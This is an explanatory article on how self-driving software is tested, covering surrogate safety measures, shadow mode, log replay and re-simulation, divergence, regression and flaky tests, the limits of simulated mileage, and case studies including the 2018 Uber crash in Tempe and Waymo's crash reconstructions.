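A larger fleet gets the answer sooner, but it has just as many accidents along the way. At the doubled scrape rate, a fleet has about 20 scrapes in ten million miles, whether it has 100 cars or 10,000. Learning from accidents this way may be tolerable for scrapes, but not for serious injuries.

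Fleets also tend to grow by expanding into new places and hours, which can change the crash rate even if the software stays the same. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) contrasts a Tuesday-morning highway commute with a 2 a.m. weekend drive through a nightlife district. If a company expands its night service in the same month that it releases new software, engineers have to separate the effect of the hours from that of the software. Comparing only similar streets and times helps, but leaves fewer miles in each comparison.

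### Hard braking and near misses

Engineers can also count events that are much more common than crashes and may warn of them. Researchers call these surrogate safety measures. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines two that need only the movements of the road users:

- Time-to-collision is the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed its movement. A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stopped van 30 metres away has a time-to-collision of two seconds.
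- Post-encroachment time is the gap between one road user leaving a shared piece of road and another arriving there. If a cyclist clears a crossing one second before a car reaches it, the post-encroachment time is one second.

Hard braking is even easier to record, because the only measurement required is the car's own speed. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with hard braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's software for cars. Google's threshold for hard braking was a deceleration of three metres per second squared, or nearly seven miles per hour every second.

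On California's local roads, the study's averages imply that hard braking was about 4,000 times as common as crashes. A doubling in hard braking would therefore be detectable after roughly 330 miles, compared with 1.3 million miles for a doubling in crashes. This assumes that the events are independent. Hard braking probably comes in clusters, so the real distance would be longer, but still far shorter than for crashes.

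After allowing for traffic, road type, ramps and lanes, the researchers found that stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only about 1% more in California.

The study also assesses road segments, whereas engineers need to compare software releases. A busy merge can cause both hard braking and crashes, whoever is driving. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, say that their results support no conclusions about driving behaviour independent of location. On drivers, however, *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) reports that earlier research generally supports hard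 braking, swerving and sudden acceleration as predictors of crash risk.

That relationship may not hold for software, which can make different mistakes from people. A car brakes hard if it mistakes exhaust fumes for an obstacle, but may not brake at all if it fails to detect a pedestrian. A release with worse perception could therefore produce fewer hard-braking events than the one before.

The California DMV made hard braking one of its official safety metrics in April 2026. Its *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has companies record what the system identified as the reason for braking, with "no recognized object" as one option. They also record the distance to the object and the closing speed, so anyone with the report can calculate the time-to-collision. This information should help separate false braking from real emergencies. But the reports will miss cases where a car doesn't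 brake because it failed to detect a pedestrian.

Near misses have a similar weakness. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the relationship between near misses and crashes varies with the setting and the chosen threshold. It considers such measures reliable for ranking situations by severity, but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. Burton is more hopeful about extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the worst events observed so far to estimate how often even worse ones will happen. It could estimate a failure rate from near misses, but only under assumptions that other evidence would have to confirm.

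### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, new software runs on a car and receives live sensor data while a person or an older version of the software drives. Engineers then look for cases where the new software would have acted differently.

Tesla is the best-known user. The company told the California DMV, in a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, that hundreds of thousands of its customers' cars could test features this way. It compared the features with its existing driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and with how people drove. The technique can also be used on a much smaller scale. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a mode in which the sensors and computers run but have no electronic connection to the steering, brakes or accelerator.

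Running untested software in cars without giving it control exposes it to real roads without the danger of letting it drive. If 300,000 cars each drove 200 miles a week, they would cover 60 million miles a week and meet a situation that arises once in ten million miles about six times.

The cars still have to detect which moments matter. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described in 2021 how the company did this for its object-detection software. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that the team spent four months developing more than 200 triggers, such as a disagreement between cameras or between a camera and the radar. In shadow mode, the team compared the new network's output with the old network's, the radar data and the driver's behaviour. The engineers turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the training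 data and retrained the network. They did this seven times and ended up with a million ten-second videos, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

This works well for perception, since a parked lorry is in the same place whichever software is running, but less well for driving decisions. If the new software's planned action differs from the driver's, the driver may be the one who is wrong, or both actions may be safe. A trigger based on such differences also won't record cases where the software and the driver make the same mistake. The Chinese car website 42HOW spoke to managers at carmakers and self-driving companies and reported that shadow mode may have been "mythologized".

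Engineers also cannot convert a count of disagreements into a crash rate, because an open-loop test such as shadow mode cannot show how many of the disputed decisions would have ended in a collision.

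## Running new software on recorded drives

Shadow mode needs a car on the road, but engineers can make much the same comparison with log replay, which means running new software on recorded sensor data instead of live data. They can repeat the run after every change, and every version gets exactly the same rain, glare and badly parked vans.

### From a drive to a test

A log has to contain enough to rebuild both the scene and the car's response to it. In *Using Divergence to Conduct Log-Based Simulations*, a Waymo patent, Nygaard, Xu and Stout (2021) describe a log that holds the raw sensor data, the objects the software detected, its predictions of their movement and the paths it planned. The log also holds the car's actual position, heading and speed, and the inputs and outputs of its systems. Engineers can therefore trace a bad decision back to where it began in the software.

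Sensor recordings take up a lot of storage. For nuPlan, a public test of planning software, the robotaxi company Motional recorded 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, put the sensor data at more than 200 terabytes, or over 150 gigabytes an hour. Motional published only a tenth of the sensor data.

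Cameras, lidar and radar measure at different moments, so the car stamps each measurement with the time. During replay, a program passes the measurements to the software in their original order and at the original intervals. If the clocks of a camera and a lidar differ by a twentieth of a second, a van passing at 20 metres per second will be a metre further along in one record than in the other, and the software might take it for two vehicles.

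The sensors also have to be aligned with each other. monoDrive's *Data Processing*, a guide to a simulation product, explains how to adjust a lidar's angle until the bright reflections from painted road markings line up with the markings themselves. One example correction, of 0.3 degrees, shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away by 26 centimetres.

Most driving is uneventful, so engineers test new software on short segments of recorded drives. Nygaard and colleagues describe segments of about a minute. People can pick them by hand, or software can select them by type of event or at random, for instance by sampling 1% of all autonomous drives. At Aurora, a second operator in the passenger seat flags unusual moments during the drive. nuPlan's software searches its logs for 73 types of situation, using clues such as vehicle speeds. Random selection is useful because hand-picked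 segments show problems that somebody has already noticed.

### Open-loop replay

In open-loop replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new software and compare its output with a reference answer. Like shadow mode, this works better for testing perception than for testing driving decisions.

Recorded drives are useful for testing perception because they contain the flaws of real sensors, which are hard to reproduce artificially. Some of Aurora's perception tests measure overall performance, such as how many pedestrians the software identifies correctly, and others check one ability, such as detecting a cyclist right beside the car. Aurora needs both because software that does well on average can still fail at close range.

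People can label the logs to provide the reference answers, but that is slow. nuPlan's developers instead used a second perception program that runs after the drive. It doesn't have to keep up with the car, and it can use later frames as well as earlier ones, which helps when, for example, a cyclist disappears behind a bus and comes out on the other side. The developers also inferred the state of the traffic lights from the movement of vehicles, since vehicles moving through a junction in one direction probably have a green light. But Karnchanachari and colleagues left out night driving and heavy rain because the program's labels would have been worse, even though a developer would particularly want to test in those conditions.

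Engineers usually score a planner by the distance between its planned path and the human driver's. Suppose the planned positions after one, two and three seconds are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres from the human's. The average displacement error is then 0.6 metres and the final displacement error is 1.1 metres.

New software can show only small errors in open-loop replay and still drive badly. Suppose it steers slightly to the left, enough to move the car five centimetres in half a second. In replay, the next images still come from the recorded position, so the software never seems to be more than a few centimetres out. On the road, the same error repeated for ten seconds would put the car a metre to the left.

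Open-loop replay also can't show whether a disengagement was necessary. If a safety driver braked behind a traffic jam, the recorded car stops in every replay, even if the new software would have driven into the jam.

### Re-simulation

To find out what would have happened, engineers use re-simulation, in which the new software drives a simulated car through the recorded scene. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) describes a typical design. The company sells such tools. At each moment in the recording:

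1. The perception software processes the recorded sensor data, as in open-loop replay, and lists the road users it detects.
2. The simulator converts their positions into the simulated car's frame of reference.
3. The planning software chooses a path, and the control software steers, accelerates or brakes.
4. A mathematical model of the vehicle works out how the car would move, and the simulator puts it in its new position.
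5. Automatic checks look for collisions and other failures, and decide whether the software passes.

The second step is necessary because perception software often reports where things are relative to the car. Suppose a road user is at position p relative to the recorded car, which is at point c on the map with heading a. The road user's place on the map is

q = c + R(a)p

where R(a) means a rotation through the angle a. If the simulated car is at c′ with heading a′, the road user's position relative to it is

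p′ = R(−a′)(q − c′)

For example, a cyclist might be 20 metres straight ahead of the recorded car. If the simulated car is three metres further back, the cyclist is 23 metres ahead of it. If the simulated car also points five degrees further left, the cyclist is still about 23 metres ahead but about two metres to the right.

This calculation corrects the positions of road users but doesn't account for which of them the sensors could detect. For example, the recorded car may have passed a parked van and detected a child behind it. A simulated car that has not yet passed the van would get the child's position too early, and could brake for someone its sensors could not detect. The error is negligible while the two cars are close together, and Nygaard and colleagues suggest reusing perception output in later simulations to save computing. When the cars are far apart, engineers need newly generated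 sensor data.

A simulator also needs a realistic model of the car, because a planner can ask for a path that no car could follow. nuPlan therefore sends every plan through a controller and a "bicycle model", which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. Such models can allow more grip than a real car has, and a planner that relied on it would pass in simulation but slide off a real road. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulator built from recorded drives, limits cornering because its model leaves out tyre slip and could otherwise take bends with a sideways acceleration several times that of gravity.

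Engineers can score the result in several ways. A test built around one event may need only a few rules, such as no collision and no braking beyond a set limit. nuPlan grades each drive from 0 to 1. It first takes a weighted average, with weights of 5 each for keeping a safe time-to-collision and making progress, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A drive with full marks for time-to-collision and speed, 0.8 for progress and nothing for comfort scores 13 out of 16, or 0.81. nuPlan then multiplies this average by marks for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress, so one serious mistake can reduce the total to zero.

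Assigning fault in a simulated collision is difficult. In AETHER, a collision is the software's fault unless its car is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. This rule keeps many unrealistic crashes from being counted against the software, but it would also excuse a car that stopped for no reason in a fast lane.

### How divergence misleads

Once the new software drives differently from the original driver, the simulated car's position starts to differ from the recorded car's. The recording becomes less relevant as this difference, called divergence, grows.

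Suppose the new software brakes 0.5 metres per second squared harder than the recorded car for three seconds. It ends up ½ × 0.5 × 3² = 2.25 metres behind its recorded position and is travelling 1.5 metres per second slower. In the recording, another car followed ten metres behind. A real driver would notice the smaller gap and slow down, but the recorded one repeats its old movements. If the difference in speed remains, the gap closes as follows:

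| Time since braking began | Distance behind recorded position | Gap to the car behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 m | 9.75 m |
| 2 seconds | 1 m | 9 m |
| 3 seconds | 2.25 m | 7.75 m |
| 5 seconds | 5.25 m | 4.75 m |
| 8.2 seconds | 10 m | None |

The crash is a false alarm, a simulated failure that would not occur on the road. Such crashes are common. In 656 simulated drives with recorded traffic, Li and colleagues found at-fault collisions in 113 and collisions that were not the software's fault in 195. Nearly all of these 195 were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed hard braking (more than four metres per second squared). The four driving models they tested came from academic research, and two had been trained on a different dataset. A company replaying logs from a release only slightly older than the new one would probably see less divergence.

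Engineers can't ignore rear-end crashes, because some are real failures. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a planner at Lyft's self-driving division, which had 60 rear collisions in log replay but only two when the surrounding traffic could react. Some of the 60 happened because the simulated car was slightly slower than the original, and others because it failed to set off at a green light. Failing to set off is a fault, even though a real driver behind the car would probably have stopped in time.

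Divergence can also cause a false pass, in which the software succeeds in simulation but would fail on the road. For example, a log might show another car cutting in eight metres ahead of the recorded car, eight seconds after the log begins. If the new software drives three metres per second faster than the recorded car did, the simulated car will be 24 metres further along by then, and the other car will move in behind it. The software will pass the cut-in test without having to respond to a cut-in.

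Bergamini and colleagues found a subtler false pass in their planner, which had learned to set off at junctions when the vehicles around it moved. In log replay those vehicles always moved, as they had in the recording, so the planner appeared to work. With reactive traffic, it sometimes waited for them indefinitely. The number of cases in which the car was too passive rose from 32 in replay to 124 with reactive traffic. The disappearance of rear collisions can explain only part of this increase, because replay had fewer than 92 of them in total.

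### Detecting and limiting divergence

Before trusting a re-simulation, Applied Intuition recommends checking that the simulated car stays close to the recorded one on a stretch of road where nothing went wrong. The result is easiest to interpret when the simulation runs the same software release that drove the original car, because any divergence then comes from the simulator rather than a software change.

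A new release will inevitably drive somewhat differently from the recorded car, so the simulator has to detect when the two have diverged too far. In the method of Nygaard and colleagues, the simulated car copies the recorded one for about five seconds by default, and then the new software takes control. The simulator compares the two cars' positions at matching times and marks a divergence point when they are, for example, one metre apart sideways or three metres apart along the lane. The sideways limit is stricter because the inventors consider moving left or right in the lane more interesting than running a little early or late. In the braking example, the simulated car reaches the three-metre limit after 3.5 seconds.

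The simulator then reruns the log, but the car follows the recording until the divergence point or a few seconds after it, when the software takes over. In the patent's example, the first run diverges after one second, so the software takes over at six seconds in the second run. That run diverges at 14 seconds, and the software takes over at that point in the third. A minute of recording can therefore supply several short tests that each start on the recorded path, instead of one long test that soon leaves it.

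Each restart also removes the consequences of the new software's earlier decisions. If the new software would have slowed down well before a junction, restarting it there at the recorded speed tests whether it can recover from the recorded approach. Engineers still need the first run to judge how the new software approaches the junction.

The patent also proposes a countdown of about five seconds that starts when the cars diverge. The simulator ignores collisions that happen after the countdown ends, or gives them a lower priority for review. The reasoning is that these later collisions are more likely to come from the outdated movements of recorded road users than from the new software.

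This is a rough filter. In the braking example, the timer runs from 3.5 to 8.5 seconds and the unrealistic crash happens at 8.2, so somebody would still have to review it. If the following car had been 12 metres behind instead of ten, the crash would have happened at 9.5 seconds and the simulator would not have counted it. The same rule could miss a real mistake that takes longer to cause a crash, such as moving into a lane that is about to close. The patent doesn't show that Waymo uses these limits in its testing today.

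Developers can also measure how far the simulated car can acceptably stray from the recorded path. Li and colleagues moved the car sideways and regenerated its camera images until a driving model's detection accuracy fell below 90% of its level on the recorded path. The limit was three metres for one model and two for another. These limits apply only to the images, because the behaviour of recorded traffic can become unrealistic much sooner.

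A simulated car can run ahead of or behind the recording. *Instantiating objects in a simulated environment based on log data* (Ashayer, Cahoon and Kabirzadeh, 2025), a patent from the robotaxi company Zoox, handles this by choosing which recorded objects to show based on the simulated car's location instead of the elapsed time. If the simulated car reaches a crossing four seconds early, the simulator shows what the real car perceived there. A pedestrian whom the real car saw on the crossing is then there when the simulated car arrives, which prevents the kind of false pass in the cut-in example. However, a pedestrian who appears four seconds early might be crossing before the lights have changed, so the simulator would have to keep the rest of the scene consistent.

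Simulated road users that react would avoid many of these problems, but the test result would then also depend on how realistically they behave. For that reason, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic to train its software and recorded traffic to test it.

### When to turn a log into a scenario

When a recording is too restrictive, engineers can extract the road layout and the road users' actions from the log and build an editable scenario. *Generating Autonomous Vehicle Simulation Data from Logged Data*, a patent application from Aurora (Wyrwas, Box and Smith, 2022), describes each road user by type and by how it moves. For example, instead of listing a pedestrian's exact positions, a scenario could specify an adult who steps off the kerb at 1.4 metres per second when the car is 30 metres away. The pedestrian then steps out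 at that distance however fast the car is going, and engineers can change either number.

Kodiak AI, an American developer of self-driving trucks, used both approaches for one incident. On the I-45 motorway between Dallas and Houston, a vehicle suddenly pulled over from the middle lane and stopped on the hard shoulder. Kodiak's truck moved over to give it room, but later than it should have. According to Kodiak AI's *The virtual road ahead*, the perception software was not using long-distance measurements well enough, so it detected the manoeuvre only once the vehicle was on the shoulder.

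Finding and fixing this fault required the original log. A scenario that gave the planner a perfect list of vehicles would have removed the late detection, and the truck would have passed the test. *Collision Evaluation for Log-Based Simulations*, a related Waymo patent by Nygaard, McCarthy and Stout (2022), gives the same reason for not replacing every recorded road user with a simulated one.

In re-simulation, the improved software detected the vehicle from further away and changed lanes earlier. The earlier lane change would count as divergence under the one-metre limit in Waymo's divergence patent, because the simulated truck was in a different lane from the real one for a while. A divergence warning therefore means that the recording may no longer be a fair test, and it can occur even when the new software has made no mistake.

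Kodiak then added an artificial vehicle to the recording, in the lane the truck was trying to enter. The truck stayed in its lane and slowed down. To test the same situation at night, the company had to build a fully synthetic version, because the recording contained only daytime images. Kodiak also abandons re-simulation when the truck's new behaviour would have made another driver act very differently.

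Extracted scenarios are easier to reuse than recordings. Applied Intuition (2022) says they usually still work after the software changes and can be used in other vehicle programmes, while re-simulation reproduces the exact content and timing of the original signals. If a company replaces its lidar, its old recordings no longer match what its new cars detect, but a scenario that describes a pedestrian's movements remains usable.

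The trucking start-up Ike used both recorded drives and simulated scenarios to test its software. Unreal Engine (2020), whose game engine Ike used for the scenarios, reports that Ike valued recorded drives for the "nuanced imperfections" of real sensors and scenarios for traffic that reacted. Ike's designers could also add artificial noise to the simulated detections, but they had to choose the noise themselves.

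### How a road failure becomes a regression test

Once engineers have a log of a failure, they can use it to prevent the same failure in every later release. Applied Intuition divides the work into five steps:

1. Create a test from the log and confirm that the current software fails it.
2. Step through the test to find the cause.
3. Change the code.
4. Run the test again to confirm that the software now passes.
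5. Add the test to a permanent collection, called a regression suite, which runs automatically as the software changes.

The first step, reproducing the original failure with the old software, is easy to skip. Without it, passing the test after the change doesn't show that the change fixed the failure, because the old software might have passed too.

The fourth step shows only that the change fixed the problem in this one recording. Kodiak therefore also ran its new perception software on its wider collection of situations and found no significant regressions, though it published no figures. The company tests every code change against hundreds of scenarios and each day's build against a larger set. Torc, another truck developer, also repeatedly replays its recorded scenes as tests.

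Engineers can find the limits of a fix by varying the test, a technique called fuzzing. If the test involves another car cutting in front, they might shorten the gap between the two vehicles in steps until the software fails. If the software used to fail at 12 metres and now fails at eight, the fix has improved the limit by four metres, and engineers can tell that a later release has got worse if it fails at ten.

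Some failures cannot be fixed right away, perhaps because the sensors' range is too short. Applied Intuition suggests putting these in a separate "progression suite", which measures progress towards a goal. If they stayed in the regression suite, it would fail every time, and engineers might start to ignore it.

Regression tests based on logs can also stop testing what they were built to test without anyone noticing. For example, a test may replay a drive in which another vehicle cut in front of the car. Each new release may drive a little differently from the car in the recording, until the other vehicle cuts in behind it and the test always passes. To prevent this, engineers can require the other vehicle to come within a certain distance of the car, and treat the test as invalid if it doesn't.

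### Why the same test can give different results

A regression test is most useful if the same software always gets the same result, but timing is one thing that can change the result. In a car, the driving software runs on a computer chosen for the job, but re-simulations often run on slower rented machines. Suppose the software needs 0.15 seconds to process each 0.1 seconds of the recording. If the simulator doesn't wait for it, then after three seconds the software is still working on data that is a second old. It brakes late, and because the delay depends on how busy the machine is, it may brake at a different moment in the next run.

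Results are repeatable on any machine if the simulator controls the clock and advances simulated time only when the software has finished each step. But this also hides real delays, so engineers still need hardware-in-the-loop tests to find them.

The simulator also introduces variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (running several processes at once) as sources. If two processes finish in a different order, the software may receive its inputs in a different order. The effect may last only one frame in an open loop, but in a closed loop a slightly different steering command changes the car's position, which changes the next command and can turn a near miss into a collision.

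Some developers aim to remove all of this variation. Pete Melick, Ike's head of simulation, rejected the common criticism that game engines cannot give identical results and said that Ike's simulator did. Others decide how much variation they can tolerate. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) ran the same junction scenarios repeatedly, measured how far the road users' paths varied, and compared this with a set tolerance.

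When Li and colleagues repeated their simulations without changing anything, about 5% of the outcomes for one driving model and 6% for another switched between collision and no collision. They had fixed the starting values of their random-number generators, but the outcomes still varied. At 5%, about 50 results in a suite of 1,000 tests would differ between two runs of identical software, so a change that broke ten tests would be hard to spot.

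Tests that pass and fail unpredictably are called flaky. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that they can block a new version of the software that has nothing wrong with it. Rerunning a failed test and accepting a pass makes this less likely, but also hides faults that occur only some of the time. If a release hits a cyclist in one run out of five, it will pass a single retry four times out of five. Running the test 20 times gives a 99% chance of at least one collision, and engineers can then compare the collision rate with that of the previous release.

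## What replay gains in speed and safety

A simulator can repeat every road test 20 times in about an hour, which nobody could do on the road. Suppose a developer has 10,000 recorded events of 20 seconds each. Replaying them one after another would take about 56 hours. If 1,000 machines split the events evenly, each replays ten and finishes in 200 seconds, so 20 rounds take about 67 minutes.

This assumes that the machines run at real-time speed. At two-thirds of that speed, one round takes five minutes.

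### Where the speed comes from

Replay saves time by skipping uneventful driving as well as by using many machines at once. If a car meets one event worth testing every ten miles, a fleet has to drive 100,000 miles to record 10,000 events, which takes 4,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. Replaying only the events takes 56 hours, which makes the test 72 times shorter, and splitting them among 1,000 machines makes it 1,000 times shorter again.

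Engineers can also turn one recorded event into 125 tests by trying five values each for the other car's speed, its distance and the moment it brakes. The same machines could still run the tests for all 10,000 events overnight, in about seven hours.

The variations matter because the recorded version of an event is usually harmless. Waymo gives the example of a car following too closely at an intersection. The driver behind will probably brake in time in any one case, so engineers need many versions to include a driver who is distracted and brakes late. But 125 versions of one event are less useful than 125 separate events, because they can show in detail how the software handles a tailgater without testing it on other hazards, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

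### What stays slow

Extra machines do little to speed up the work before and after the simulation. The table continues the same example, using nuPlan's 150 gigabytes of sensor data per hour and a connection of one gigabit per second. It assumes that labelling an event takes ten minutes and that 2% of the results need three minutes of human review.

| Step | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading the recordings | 19 hours | Once |
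| Labelling the events by hand for perception tests | 1,667 hours of work | Once |
| Running the simulations | 3 minutes 20 seconds | For every version |
| Reviewing 200 results | 10 hours of work | For every version |

Doubling the number of machines would save 100 seconds per version, while halving the number of results that need review would save five hours of work. Automatic checks that raise few false alarms therefore save more time than faster computers. Even with ten hours of review, the engineers have an answer within a day or two, compared with five weeks for the road test of scraped vehicles.

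New events take longer because someone has to find them in the logs and turn them into tests, which took Aurora days. Once the tests exist, the cycle can be quick. In *Thoughts on a wild year and behind-the-scenes milestones*, Urmson (2021) wrote that Aurora could make, test and validate software improvements on the same day, with trucks in Texas running several test shifts daily.

### Why simulated miles are weak evidence

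Developers often publish how much they simulate. By June 2021, according to Urmson, Aurora's virtual tests had covered the "equivalent" of more than five billion road miles and were adding 22 million a day. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced that Aurora would triple its simulations to more than 12 million a day by the end of 2021, using hundreds of thousands of virtual processors at once. Waymo (2026) reports "billions of miles in virtual worlds".

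At 22 million simulated miles a day, Aurora would cover the 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's zero-death test in 12.5 days, while their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years. But covering that distance in simulation would not prove that Aurora's trucks are as safe as human drivers.

The miles are an estimate. According to a footnote in Urmson's post, the tests contain far more difficult interactions than normal driving does, and Aurora estimates how far a vehicle would have to drive to encounter them. The total therefore depends on how rare Aurora thinks each interaction is. The post also mentions "over a million virtual miles a day" without explaining how that figure relates to the 22 million.

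The result depends heavily on the choice of conversion. Aurora's software made nearly 2.3 million left turns across oncoming traffic in simulation before it first made one on a real road. AWS equates these with 20,000 hours of driving practice, or about 31 seconds per turn, which seems to count only the turn itself. If a car on the road made one such turn every ten minutes, it would need more than 380,000 hours to make as many.

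Simulated miles also don't fit the zero-event formula, which assumes that test miles resemble the driving the cars will do in service and that every mile brings a new chance of failure. Replaying the same 10,000 events a thousand times with the same software adds very little evidence after the first few rounds.

Simulating more miles also reduces only random errors. If a simulator gives the tyres too much grip on wet roads, the simulated car will stop too easily however many miles it drives. Outsiders would learn more from the number of different events in a test suite, and how many of them a release fails, than from the mileage.

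In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), a sceptic asks, "Where's the ground truth?" Waymo responds with its crash record over 127 million driverless miles. This record is good evidence about its cars, but it comes from the road and doesn't show which of Waymo's simulated results were right.

### The fatal test drive in Tempe

Replay also lets unproven software fail without hurting anyone. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when it first detected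 her, 5.6 seconds before the impact.

The software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later settled on a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it did not work out that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Uber had also not designed the software to expect people to cross outside marked crossings.

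The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, avoiding the crash would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and the company had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alarm and hit her at 39 miles per hour.

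Uber was relying on the safety driver to intervene. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

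Uber had also removed two safeguards. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but the company had not corrected the fault.

Replay might have shown Uber that its software was losing track of people. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from marked crossings, so the company probably had recordings of such encounters, which it could have re-simulated without the drivers' interventions. A synthetic scenario that gave the planner each pedestrian's correct type and movement would have missed the problem, just as it would have hidden the late detection in Kodiak's truck.

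Both companies simulated the crash afterwards. Volvo tested its emergency braking with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber ran the simulation with its software from September 2018, which identified her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result is less impressive because Uber already knew which failure it had to correct.

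### Crashes that safety drivers prevented

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall and colleagues (2020) used simulation to estimate which crashes Waymo's safety drivers had prevented by taking over. They studied 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. They counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

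For each disengagement, the researchers simulated the next few seconds as if the software had kept driving. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded position, they replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. They counted a contact only if the two still touched.

Waymo simulated the disengagements with the software version that was on the car at the time. A newer version would have had an unfair advantage, because Waymo had already used those disengagements to improve it. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash did not have this safeguard.

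The study found 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. The cars actually touched something 20 times, but in two of those cases the simulation predicted a worse outcome without the takeover, so the researchers counted those two as simulated.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
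| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stationary Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

A safety driver can brake when someone pulls out of a side road, but can do little about a car coming from behind. The simulated contacts therefore show that crossing and turning vehicles were as important a danger as rear-end crashes, while the actual contacts alone suggest that rear-end crashes were almost the only danger. Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of these were simulated. All eight involved a mistake by another road user, such as a lorry driver who failed to stop at a stop sign.

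The number of simulated contacts depends heavily on how other road users are assumed to react. Schwall and colleagues gave each one a single response, although real reaction times vary. They found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, and 27 led to a simulated contact, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements. If one in 1,000 of the disengagements counted as contact-free would have ended in a contact, perhaps because another driver was looking at a phone, the number of simulated contacts would nearly double.

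A simulation can also predict a crash that might not have happened on the road. In the head-on case, a driver in the wrong lane was heading towards the Waymo car late at night. An alert driver might have avoided it, but the researchers assumed that this one was too impaired or tired to swerve, so in the simulation the other vehicle hit the stationary Waymo car at 29 miles per hour.

None of the 47 contacts would have been expected to cause severe injuries, but 6.1 million miles is too few to show that such crashes are rare. At the human crash rate in Waymo's later comparison, human drivers would have about a 28% chance of driving that far without a crash that caused a serious injury or death.

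### Waymo's software in fatal crashes

Waymo reconstructed past fatal crashes in simulation to test its software in severe crashes without waiting for new ones. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes recorded between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. They were left with 72 after excluding crashes that had no usable records, happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, or involved no suitable vehicle for the software to drive.

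An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing that the client was Waymo. The researchers then replaced each suitable driver in turn with Waymo's software. The software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action began the crash, in 52 simulations and the responder, who had to react, in 39.

The software would often have driven more slowly than the original driver, arrived too late to meet the other vehicle, and passed the test without having to avoid a collision. The researchers therefore adjusted the simulated car's starting point so that the two vehicles would collide unless the software acted to prevent it. They ran every simulation five times and kept the worst result.

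| Waymo's role | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four that the software made less severe, another vehicle turned left across the car's path. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury from 48% to 37% in the crash where it helped least and from 11% to 0.7% in the one where it helped most. It avoided a collision in all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist in Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021).

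The perfect score as initiator is the less surprising result, because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without leaving enough room, and software that follows the traffic rules is unlikely to do so. The simulations tested whether Waymo's software would repeat fatal human mistakes, but not whether it would make new ones. A study of human crashes would be unlikely to reveal a failure like the one in Tempe, where software detected a pedestrian for more than five seconds without correctly predicting where she was going.

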